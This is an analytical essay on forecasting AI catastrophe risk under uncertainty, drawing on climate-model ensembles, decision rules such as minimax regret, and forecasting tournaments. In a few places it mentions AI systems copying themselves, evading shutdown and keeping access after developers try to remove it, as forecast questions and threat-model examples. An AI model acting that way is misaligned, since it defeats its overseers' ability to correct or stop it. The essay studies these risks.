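Readers can still assume a probability when a report leaves it out. Around 2011, climate researchers introduced four scenarios for future greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed a huge expansion of coal, and nobody attached a probability to it. For its successor, SSP5-8.5, the Sixth Assessment's best estimate was about 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century. RCP8.5 was useful to scientists because strong warming makes effects easier to detect. But many papers and news stories called it "business as usual", which presented a severe possibility as a prediction of what would happen without new policies.

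In 2025, researchers designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models proposed lowering the upper limit of the emissions range. In June 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, confirmed that scientists no longer consider the top of the old range plausible, partly because of progress in clean energy. He also told delegates that many of the lowest trajectories no longer fit recent trends, because the world has made too little progress in cutting emissions, the Pacific news service PINA reported. Skea warned against confusing emissions with warming. The range of possible temperatures may not narrow as much as the range of emissions, since scientists are still unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

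He also stressed that "there are no IPCC Scenarios", only scenarios that other researchers publish and the IPCC assesses. Few readers of a headline about 4°C would know this. The IPCC's 2-meter sea-level figure is also affected, because it is based on SSP5-8.5. The ice-sheet storyline is still worth planning for, but planners now have to ask how it would unfold under lower emissions.

Researchers could have prevented much of this confusion by stating in one sentence how plausible they thought RCP8.5 was and promising to review that judgment. The scenarios for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report* also lack probabilities and could be misread in the same way. AI changes faster than energy systems, so these scenarios should probably be reviewed every few months rather than once a decade.

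### RAND's assessment of catastrophic risks

The US government has received one assessment of AI catastrophe that deliberately gives no probability. A 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, and the department asked RAND for help. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) cover AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. (This is Anu Narayanan of RAND, not Arvind Narayanan.) They give numbers where the evidence allows, such as about one supereruption every 15,000 years. For AI, they call the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and write that this likelihood depends on human decisions, among many other factors.

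They don't rely on probabilities because the evidence for several of the risks is too sparse, and they expect that even structured surveys of experts would fall short for the newest or least understood ones. They also think that ranking such different risks by probability would hide more than it revealed, since nobody can calculate a decision to start a war the way astronomers calculate orbits. Instead, they ask the same questions about each risk: how it could unfold, what it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is.

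For the most uncertain risks, Willis and colleagues recommend testing combinations of policies against many scenarios, choosing those that work across a wide range of them, and adjusting the policies as people learn more. They favor measures that help against several dangers at once, such as making society more resilient. They did not run these tests themselves, because their task was to assess the risks, not manage them.

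The assessment also shows that avoiding probabilities doesn't guarantee clarity. Its summary says uncertainty makes it hard to determine with any confidence how the risk from AI will change over the next decade, but a later table lists that risk as "increasing". The assessment marks response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because AI's pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. But it also says AI could make pandemics and nuclear war more likely, and it lists recovery measures for both.

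The biggest gap is in setting priorities. A government with a fixed budget has to divide it between asteroids and AI, and a description of how each disaster could unfold doesn't show how much to spend on each. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), also from RAND, may help with the choice among AI policies. It surveyed 24 US experts in several rounds to find the most promising measures. The survey could supply the list of policies for a stress test, though it isn't one itself.

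### Choosing by regret

Once people have a list of policies and a list of futures, they can compare the policies in a small table. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | AI advances and is easy to control | AI advances and is hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Testing before release | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Pause | 10 | 25 | 15 |

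A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the same future. If AI is hard to control, the best policy is a pause, with a loss of 15. Testing has a loss of 30, so its regret is 15.

| Policy | Stalls | Easy to control | Hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Testing before release | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Pause | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

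The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is testing. The rule doesn't need probabilities, but someone still had to estimate the nine losses in the table, which makes the table a crude model.

The choice of decision rule matters as much as the figures, because other rules lead to other policies. A minister who wants the smallest worst-case loss would choose the pause, which never loses more than 25. One who wants the policy that does best in the most futures would choose light rules, which do best in two of the three.

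Users of robust decision making often prefer to choose the policy that is good enough in the widest range of futures, a rule that philosophers call robust satisficing. If "good enough" means a regret of 15 or less, testing passes in all three futures and the other policies pass in two. If it means 8 or less, light rules pass in two futures and the others in only one. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether this rule is a sound norm for long-term policy, and look for support in voting theory as well as decision theory. Voting theory is relevant because counting the futures in which a policy is good enough is much like counting the voters who approve of a candidate.

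The minimax regret choice can also change when someone adds a policy that the rule would never select. Suppose the addition is a permanent ban on advanced AI, with losses of 40, 90 and 0. Its largest regret is 90, which rules it out. But because its loss is 0 when AI is hard to control, adding it raises the regret of testing in that future from 15 to 30 and the regret of the pause from 0 to 15. The rule now selects the pause, which has the smallest maximum regret, at 25. A lobbyist could therefore change the result by proposing an extreme policy that nobody would adopt.

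The table also combines deaths, lost income and lost freedom into one number, and people with different values will disagree about how to weigh them. In the discussion under the forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, the author recommends keeping such goals separate. Analysts can then reject any policy if another does better on at least one goal and no worse on the rest, and leave the remaining trade-offs to the decision-makers.

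### Which futures to include

One objection is that the people who choose which futures to consider bring probabilities back in without stating them. If the minister's advisers leave out the future in which AI is hard to control, the effect is the same as giving it a probability of zero, and light rules then have no regret.

Including that future can be just as decisive. Suppose its losses are 100 times larger, as they might be with extinction. The largest regret is then 1,500 for testing and still 25 for the pause, so minimax regret now selects the pause, whether that future has a 25% chance or one in a billion. The objection is therefore largely right about this rule, which considers every listed future regardless of its probability and ignores all others.

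Counting the futures in which a policy does best also assumes probabilities, because it treats each future as equally likely. If an analyst divides the hard-to-control future into three versions, the share of futures in which light rules are best falls from two in three to two in five, although nothing about the world has changed. For the same reason, a policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated futures doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of success.

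Still, deciding that a future belongs on the list requires much less knowledge than giving it a probability. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% can agree to include it. Analysts can let each side add the futures it takes seriously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out three views of AI's trajectory, which would be a reasonable start. Analysts can then add or drop futures one at a time and report which ones change the choice of policy.

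The best safeguard is to bring probabilities back openly at the end. Suppose the other two futures in the first table are equally likely. Light rules then have the lowest expected loss if the chance that AI is hard to control is below about 10%. Testing is best between 10 and 40%, and the pause is best above 40%. So a minister who picks testing by minimax regret is acting as if the chance were between 10 and 40%. A skeptic who puts it at 0.1% could fairly complain that the rule wasn't neutral, but both sides can now see that they disagree about this probability.

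### The break-even question

A single precaution needs only a break-even probability, like the 0.2% for the $10 billion measure:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution / loss it would avert

If the precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1/50, or 2%. The minister then needs to know only whether the risk exceeds 2%, not whether it is 5% or 25%.

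The break-even point rises if the precaution is imperfect. One that works half the time prevents an average loss of 25 units when the danger is real, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the danger is above 4%. Precautions can also cause harm. If a fully effective one adds a 0.5% chance of a different 50-unit loss, that adds 0.25 units of expected loss and raises the break-even point from 2% to 2.5%.

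*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) explains why regulators need a way to choose policies without probabilities. Standard cost-benefit analysis works when analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe for which this may be impossible. Leaving out a catastrophe because its probability is unknown in effect treats that probability as zero, and Farber warns that ignoring such outcomes could seriously skew the analysis.

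As with the $100 million measure, a rough probability range can be enough to make a decision. If everyone puts the risk of losing 50 units between 1% and 10%, they should all support precautions that cost less than 0.5 units and reject those that cost more than 5. They need a better estimate only for precautions that cost between those amounts.

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe fall on both sides of 2%. The skeptics put it well below 2%, the concerned group puts it well above, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put it at exactly 2% for 2100 if AI progress is slow.

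Asking forecasters about one threshold makes their task easier, but the skeptics and the concerned group still disagree, so the minister has to decide whose judgment about the 2% threshold to trust.

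## Whether forecasters have shown skill on questions like these

A minister deciding whose judgment about a 2% threshold to trust would ask who has been right before. No one has a track record on AI catastrophe, so the minister can only look at how well people predicted other things and judge how much of that skill carries over.

Research on forecasting skill mainly covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period more than 130 times as long. Philip Tetlock and colleagues did find that experts could beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies over 25 years on some questions about slow-moving trends in world politics. But those experts were much less accurate over 25 years than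 over two, and AI isn't a slow-moving trend.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, other specific dangers or long-run risk in general. Over four stages, participants refined their own forecasts and then discussed them in teams, and they had to write down their reasons.

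The tournament's organizers couldn't pay forecasters for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. It recommends reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict other forecasters' answers and earn more when those predictions are accurate. The tournament used this method for dates after 2030 and also gave prizes for good written arguments.

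Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
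| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so their estimates probably reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of AI. The two groups agreed more about priorities, and both gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

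Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. A high score is useful evidence that a forecaster was paying attention, but it can't rule out a mistake that the whole group shares.

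The tournament also paid people to persuade others, but neither side changed the other's views much in four months. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts need not reflect bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more advanced systems would also give ordinary forecasts for the next two years. Their overestimate of other people's worry is harder to explain without bias.

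The experts may also have been an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement takes extinction risks very seriously. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

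### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
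| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four results were independent, they would together favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are probably closer to one piece of evidence than four, because the same improvement in language models caused them all. The odds from any single result, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, may be a fairer figure.

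On climate technology, however, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. So just assuming that technology arrives sooner than forecasters expect won't correct such forecasts.

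Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the average individual did not beat either of two mechanical rules, predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

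The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. This limits what we can learn about catastrophe from their success. Someone who always predicts no disaster can have an excellent score until one happens.

The institute also found no sign that the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A weak relationship could have gone unnoticed with so few questions, most of which weren't about AI. Even so, the result undercuts two popular arguments: that 0.38% is more credible because superforecasters are better forecasters, and that 3% is more credible because the experts were less surprised by AI progress.

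More questions will resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

### The skeptics and the concerned group

To find out why the two sides disagreed, the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, which produced the 0.1% and 25% estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, whom they found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. They chose skeptics who had put the probability of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The 250-fold gap therefore shows how far apart informed people can be, but it doesn't measure the spread of opinion among AI experts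 or any other group.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the response of governments and the public to recent AI advances, not the skeptics' arguments. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

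Despite their different headline figures, the two groups gave similar forecasts on other questions. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

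Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments without real examples.

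Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions that might change people's minds, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasts. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then think about existential catastrophe by 2100. The median answers to five of the questions were:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
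|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| A panel chosen by the concerned group accepts a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
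| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

A question is informative only if it has a reasonably likely answer that would change someone's estimate. The question about evaluators did the most to narrow the gap between the groups. A "yes" would multiply the skeptics' estimate by ten, and a "no" would slightly lower the concerned group's. Even so, for a typical pair of participants, one from each side, the answer should on average narrow the gap by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

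Someone who now says 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later saying 1% or more, so the skeptics' small expected changes don't prove that they were stubborn. A more worrying result is that each group's most informative question was whether people who already thought like them would change their minds. This may be sensible deference to people they trust, but it would also keep the two groups in disagreement.

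The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of real-world example that the skeptics wanted. It doesn't settle the question about evaluators, who would also have to find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being turned off. But a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030 now looks too low.

### Professionals and machines on questions about the next few months

Forecasters have a much better record on short-range questions, and AI systems now do too. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with ten of the best bots on 99 questions that resolved between January and May. Typical questions in the series were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per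 question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in spring, but about 20 points a year before that. In September, AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July from its own benchmark. Forecasters had again expected slower progress. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Parity falls short of that, but it came early enough to suggest that both dates were too late.

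These contests rank forecasters against each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a raw score means little because it depends on how hard the questions are. A tie between professionals and bots therefore shows that the bots are as good as skilled people at judging the next few months, but it doesn't show how well either can forecast 2100. Bots could also cheaply answer thousands of questions about unlikely events, which no human panel has the patience to do, so researchers could learn whether events to which a model assigns a 0.1% chance happen about once in a thousand times.

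### The timeline revisions of 2026

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability fall between questions about next quarter's car deliveries and estimates of extinction risk. In 2026, several people sharply changed their timelines for AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier, and the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved.

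On November 10, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* made a much larger change. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil, who had not moved as far, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

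Do such large changes show that forecasters respond to evidence, or that their estimates were never worth much? Probability theory gives a partial test. If a forecaster starts at probability p and handles evidence correctly, then by the time the question resolves:

expected sum of the squared changes = p × (1 − p)

Someone who starts at 30% should expect the squared changes in their forecast to total 0.21. One jump from 30% to 70% adds 0.16, which is unremarkable. Six swings between 30% and 70% would add 0.96, which would suggest that the forecaster was reacting to noise.

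The direction of a good forecaster's updates also shouldn't be predictable. The project's three updates in 2026 all moved toward earlier dates. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would move in the same direction one time in four, so this alone is weak evidence that the authors reacted too slowly. The evidence looks stronger alongside the tournament, where both groups underestimated AI on every benchmark in the table.

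The August update is harder to defend. The forecasters reported more confidence, then changed their forecasts dramatically 12 weeks later. Perhaps the new evidence was unusually strong, but the main piece was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, and that estimate could be wrong. The forecasters seem to have been too sure in August and to have made the November revision in a real response to events. The new dates will probably change too.

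Earlier dates for advanced AI should also affect estimates of extinction. Hadshar reports that superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey after the tournament gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, but 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. For AI experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore raises the superforecasters' median about fourfold, though the experts' is still six times as high. Someone who now expects AGI well before 2070 can't simply quote the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the superforecasters' follow-up answers imply a figure closer to 1%.

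This kind of progress may not affect the rest of the disagreement at all. Patel gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason for changing dates. In the 2023 study, the skeptics had put the chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030 at 20%, and the concerned group at 10%. If AI did solve them, the skeptics' estimate of the risk would have been 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so neither group saw success in mathematics as much of a reason to worry more.

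### How far ahead a probability deserves trust

For questions such as next year's losses from cybercrime, which resolve within a year or two and resemble ones forecasters often answer, a minister can reasonably plan on the median forecast of a skilled group. Forecasters have a weaker record on technology three years ahead. For those questions, the minister should start from the current trend and, for AI in particular, allow a generous chance that progress will be faster than experts expect. A predicted date for a new level of AI ability is best read as the forecaster's current view, which they will probably revise within a few months.

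Forecasters have shown some skill on slow political trends over 25 years. Their track record doesn't make a 0.38% estimate of the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe before 2100 more credible than a 3% estimate, or a 0.1% estimate more credible than a 25% one. The minister can use track records to decide whose forecasts of next year's AI incidents to rely on, but not to determine whether the risk of catastrophe is above 2%.

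## What agreement among models or experts is worth

If track records can't settle whose estimate to trust, the minister might give more weight to a figure that many experts agree on. This is reasonable if the experts would have made different mistakes, but if they read the same papers and start from the same assumptions, they can easily all be wrong in the same direction. Climate scientists have this problem with their models, but they can compare the models with measured temperatures, and this has let them work out how much of the agreement is repetition.

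### An ensemble is whatever models exist

For each IPCC assessment, modeling centers around the world run the same experiments with their climate models and pool the results. Climate scientists call such a set of models an ensemble. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) examined the 2007 assessment's ensemble of 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries. The models came from whichever centers had the interest and resources to contribute, and most centers submitted only their best model, so the ensemble was not chosen to represent every reasonable way of modeling the climate.

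The spread of an ensemble is therefore not a probability distribution. If 20 of 23 models project more than 2°C of warming, the chance of more than 2°C isn't necessarily 20 in 23. Each modeling center tries to build the most realistic model it can, and none looks for the most extreme warming the evidence allows, so the ensemble probably underrepresents the extremes.

The spread can also change for reasons unrelated to the climate. In the 2007 ensemble, warming by 2100 looked more uncertain under two lower-emission scenarios than under the highest one, although uncertainty should grow roughly in proportion to warming. This happened because fewer models had run the highest scenario. When Knutti and colleagues compared only the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower scenarios shrank considerably.

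Surveys of AI experts have the same weakness. In the MIT FutureTech survey, one risk may look worse than another partly because different groups of experts rated them. Researchers could check this by adapting Knutti and colleagues' approach and comparing the two risks using only ratings from experts who rated both.

Another way to build an ensemble is to take one climate model and vary its uncertain settings, sometimes in tens of thousands of combinations. This explores the settings systematically, but every version has the same structure, so comparing them can't reveal a structural error. Asking one AI system for the probability of catastrophe a thousand times, with slightly different prompts, produces an ensemble of this kind.

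The IPCC's Fifth Assessment, published in 2013, describes two views of whether adding climate models reduces uncertainty. In the first, each model equals the truth plus its own random error, so the errors tend to cancel and the uncertainty of the average shrinks as models are added. In the second, the real climate is more like another member of the ensemble, so extra models give a more accurate estimate of the spread but don't reduce it. IPCC reports treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty however many models there are, which implies the second view.

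A survey's confidence interval assumes that experts' answers are roughly independent. With four times as many similar experts, the MIT FutureTech survey's intervals would be roughly half as wide, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

### Models that share ancestors

Many climate models are related. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were, and the groups matched the models' histories. Models resembled each other if they came from the same institution, were successive versions of one model, or used the same atmospheric component. A 2013 sequel, also called *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with others, although the worst earlier models were no longer included. *Climate model code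 genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) reports that this dependence became a bigger problem in the latest generation because the ensemble included many more runs from the same models.

Teams that share no code can still make the same mistakes. Climate models divide the world into a grid that is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds or steep mountain ranges, so they all have to approximate them, often in similar ways.

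Knutti and colleagues measured the effect on simulations of today's temperatures. If the models' errors were independent, the average of 22 models would have about a fifth of a single model's typical error. The actual error was two to three times larger. Most of the improvement came from the first five models, and there was hardly any after ten. They calculated that about half the typical error would remain even with an infinite number of models of the same quality.

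A simple formula explains this. Suppose n sources have errors of about the same size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging these sources is as useful as averaging the following number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | 5 sources | 30 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
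| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Thirty sources with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more sources cannot raise this effective number above 1/r, where r is the correlation. The error that Knutti and colleagues expected to remain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so for today's temperatures, even an unlimited number of similar models would carry only about as much information as four independent ones.

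The MIT FutureTech survey had 214 experts in its final round. If the correlation between their errors were only 0.1, the group would be worth fewer than ten independent experts, and at 0.5 it would be worth about two. Nobody knows the actual correlation. Climate scientists can calculate the correlation for their models because they can see each model's errors, but for AI catastrophe we can see only the experts' answers, which may be similar because the experts share a mistake or because they are all correct.

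Some surveys, such as Delphi studies, make answers more alike by design. Showing participants one another's answers helps them catch their own errors, but it also spreads the errors of whoever argues best, and the answers can converge without any new evidence. Researchers who publish the final-round answers should also publish the first-round answers, which are more independent.

Averaging also reduced small errors in the climate ensemble more effectively than extreme ones, which often came from processes that many models misrepresented. A panel of AI experts probably has the same problem, because its median will cancel out one member's unusual views about robots but keep any assumption that all the members share.

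### What agreement can establish

Philosophers disagree about how much can be inferred from agreement among such models. Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) considers several arguments for trusting such agreement. It concludes that when today's models agree on an interesting hypothesis about the future climate, these arguments don't show that the hypothesis is likely to be true, or even that scientists should be significantly more confident in it.

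Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement needs very little independence to count as evidence on a yes-or-no question. An example is whether climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Each model only has to be more likely to give a value in that range when the true value is in it than when it isn't. Dethier then corrects for how similar the sources are:

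strength of all the evidence = (strengths of the separate pieces multiplied together) × (similarity of the sources if the claim is true / their similarity if it is false)

Suppose five models each give a value in the range, and each would be twice as likely to do so if the claim were true as if it were false. If the models were independent, their agreement would favor the claim by 32 to 1. If shared errors reduced that ratio by a factor of eight, the agreement would still favor the claim by 4 to 1.

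Agreement among models is little help in choosing between ranges that overlap. If every model's estimate of climate sensitivity is between 2.5 and 4°C, all the estimates fit both a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and a range of 2 to 5°C. Dethier thinks most of the interesting questions in climate modeling involve this kind of choice. Most disputes about AI risk do too. Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament agreed that AI should get the largest share of any extra money, but people could hold that view whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.38% or 3%.

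Dethier's defense of agreement also assumes that each model does at least as well as a coin flip on the question. This is a fair assumption for climate models, because scientists test them so thoroughly that they would probably have noticed one that did worse. Nobody has tested AI experts like this on questions about catastrophe. Even on the easier questions about AI benchmarks, both groups in the tournament agreed that each of the four results was unlikely, and all four happened.

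Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If one group puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, at least one must be far from what the evidence supports, so informed people can be badly wrong about this question. Even if everyone said 3%, their agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

### Calling 90% of the models "likely"

The IPCC can't calculate how far all its models might be wrong together, so its Fifth Assessment Report allowed for extra uncertainty by judgment. Under the highest-emission scenario, the models projected an average of 3.7°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The report fitted a bell curve to the models' projections, and the middle 90% of the curve ran from 2.6 to 4.8°C. Taken at face value, this range would be "very likely" on the IPCC's scale, but the report called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. It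 did the same for the other scenarios, including the lowest, where the range was 0.3 to 1.7°C.

If the range holds exactly 66% of the probability, the bell curve has to be about 1.7 times as wide as the one fitted to the models. The chance of more than 4.8°C of warming then rises from 5% to 17%, a large change for anyone planning for the worst outcomes.

The authors justified the downgrade by pointing out that the models' range for the warming that occurs while carbon dioxide is still rising matched the range that the IPCC considered likely from several kinds of evidence. They also wanted to allow for uncertainty about how strongly greenhouse gases and air pollution affect the planet's energy balance. They didn't give shared model errors as a reason, but the downgrade leaves up to a third of the probability for outcomes outside the models' range, including any that all the models miss.

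People who report forecasts about AI could widen their ranges too. Suppose nine out of ten forecasters expect a milestone between 2027 and 2040. A report could call that range "likely" and warn that there may be a one-in-three chance of an earlier or later date. The size of this correction would be more arbitrary than the IPCC's, because the IPCC had other evidence to compare with the models. Still, the forecasters' range is almost certainly too narrow if they have all extrapolated the same trend.

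This works less well when the forecasts are themselves probabilities. Calling 0.1 to 25% the "likely" range for the chance of catastrophe would confuse most readers. Bradley and colleagues propose ranges with confidence levels, which would serve the same purpose more clearly.

### Models that warmed too fast

The IPCC normally gives every model equal weight, a practice climate scientists call "model democracy". This caused problems in the Sixth Assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022) on these "hot models", 18% of the new models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. Several studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and the ones that scientists tested on the last ice age also simulated that period poorly.

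An equal-weight average of the models would have raised the projected warming, while other evidence suggested lowering it. The IPCC instead averaged the ranges from three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming. It then averaged the result with ranges from an emulator, a simple and fast climate model that it had adjusted to match the best evidence on climate sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, this lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the equal-weight average. Because the IPCC was no longer relying on the models alone, it could call the new ranges "very likely".

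The IPCC still used the fast-warming models in its maps of the effects of 1.5, 2 and 4°C of warming, according to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists. A model that reaches 4°C too early can still be informative about rainfall in a world 4°C warmer. Carbon Brief adds that researchers can use the most sensitive models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

The test that identified the problem was closely related to the question, but general tests of quality are much less useful. Knutti and colleagues found that how well a model simulated today's temperatures was almost unrelated to how much future warming it projected. They also found that the 11 best of 22 models, judged on 37 measures of the present climate, disagreed about future rainfall nearly as much as 11 models chosen at random. Similarly, in the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated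 to their estimates of long-term risk.

Anyone weighting AI forecasters by accuracy should choose questions that depend on the same mechanisms as the catastrophe being forecast. A forecaster's record on whether AI agents will keep their access after a developer tries to remove it is probably more relevant than their record on hydrogen prices.

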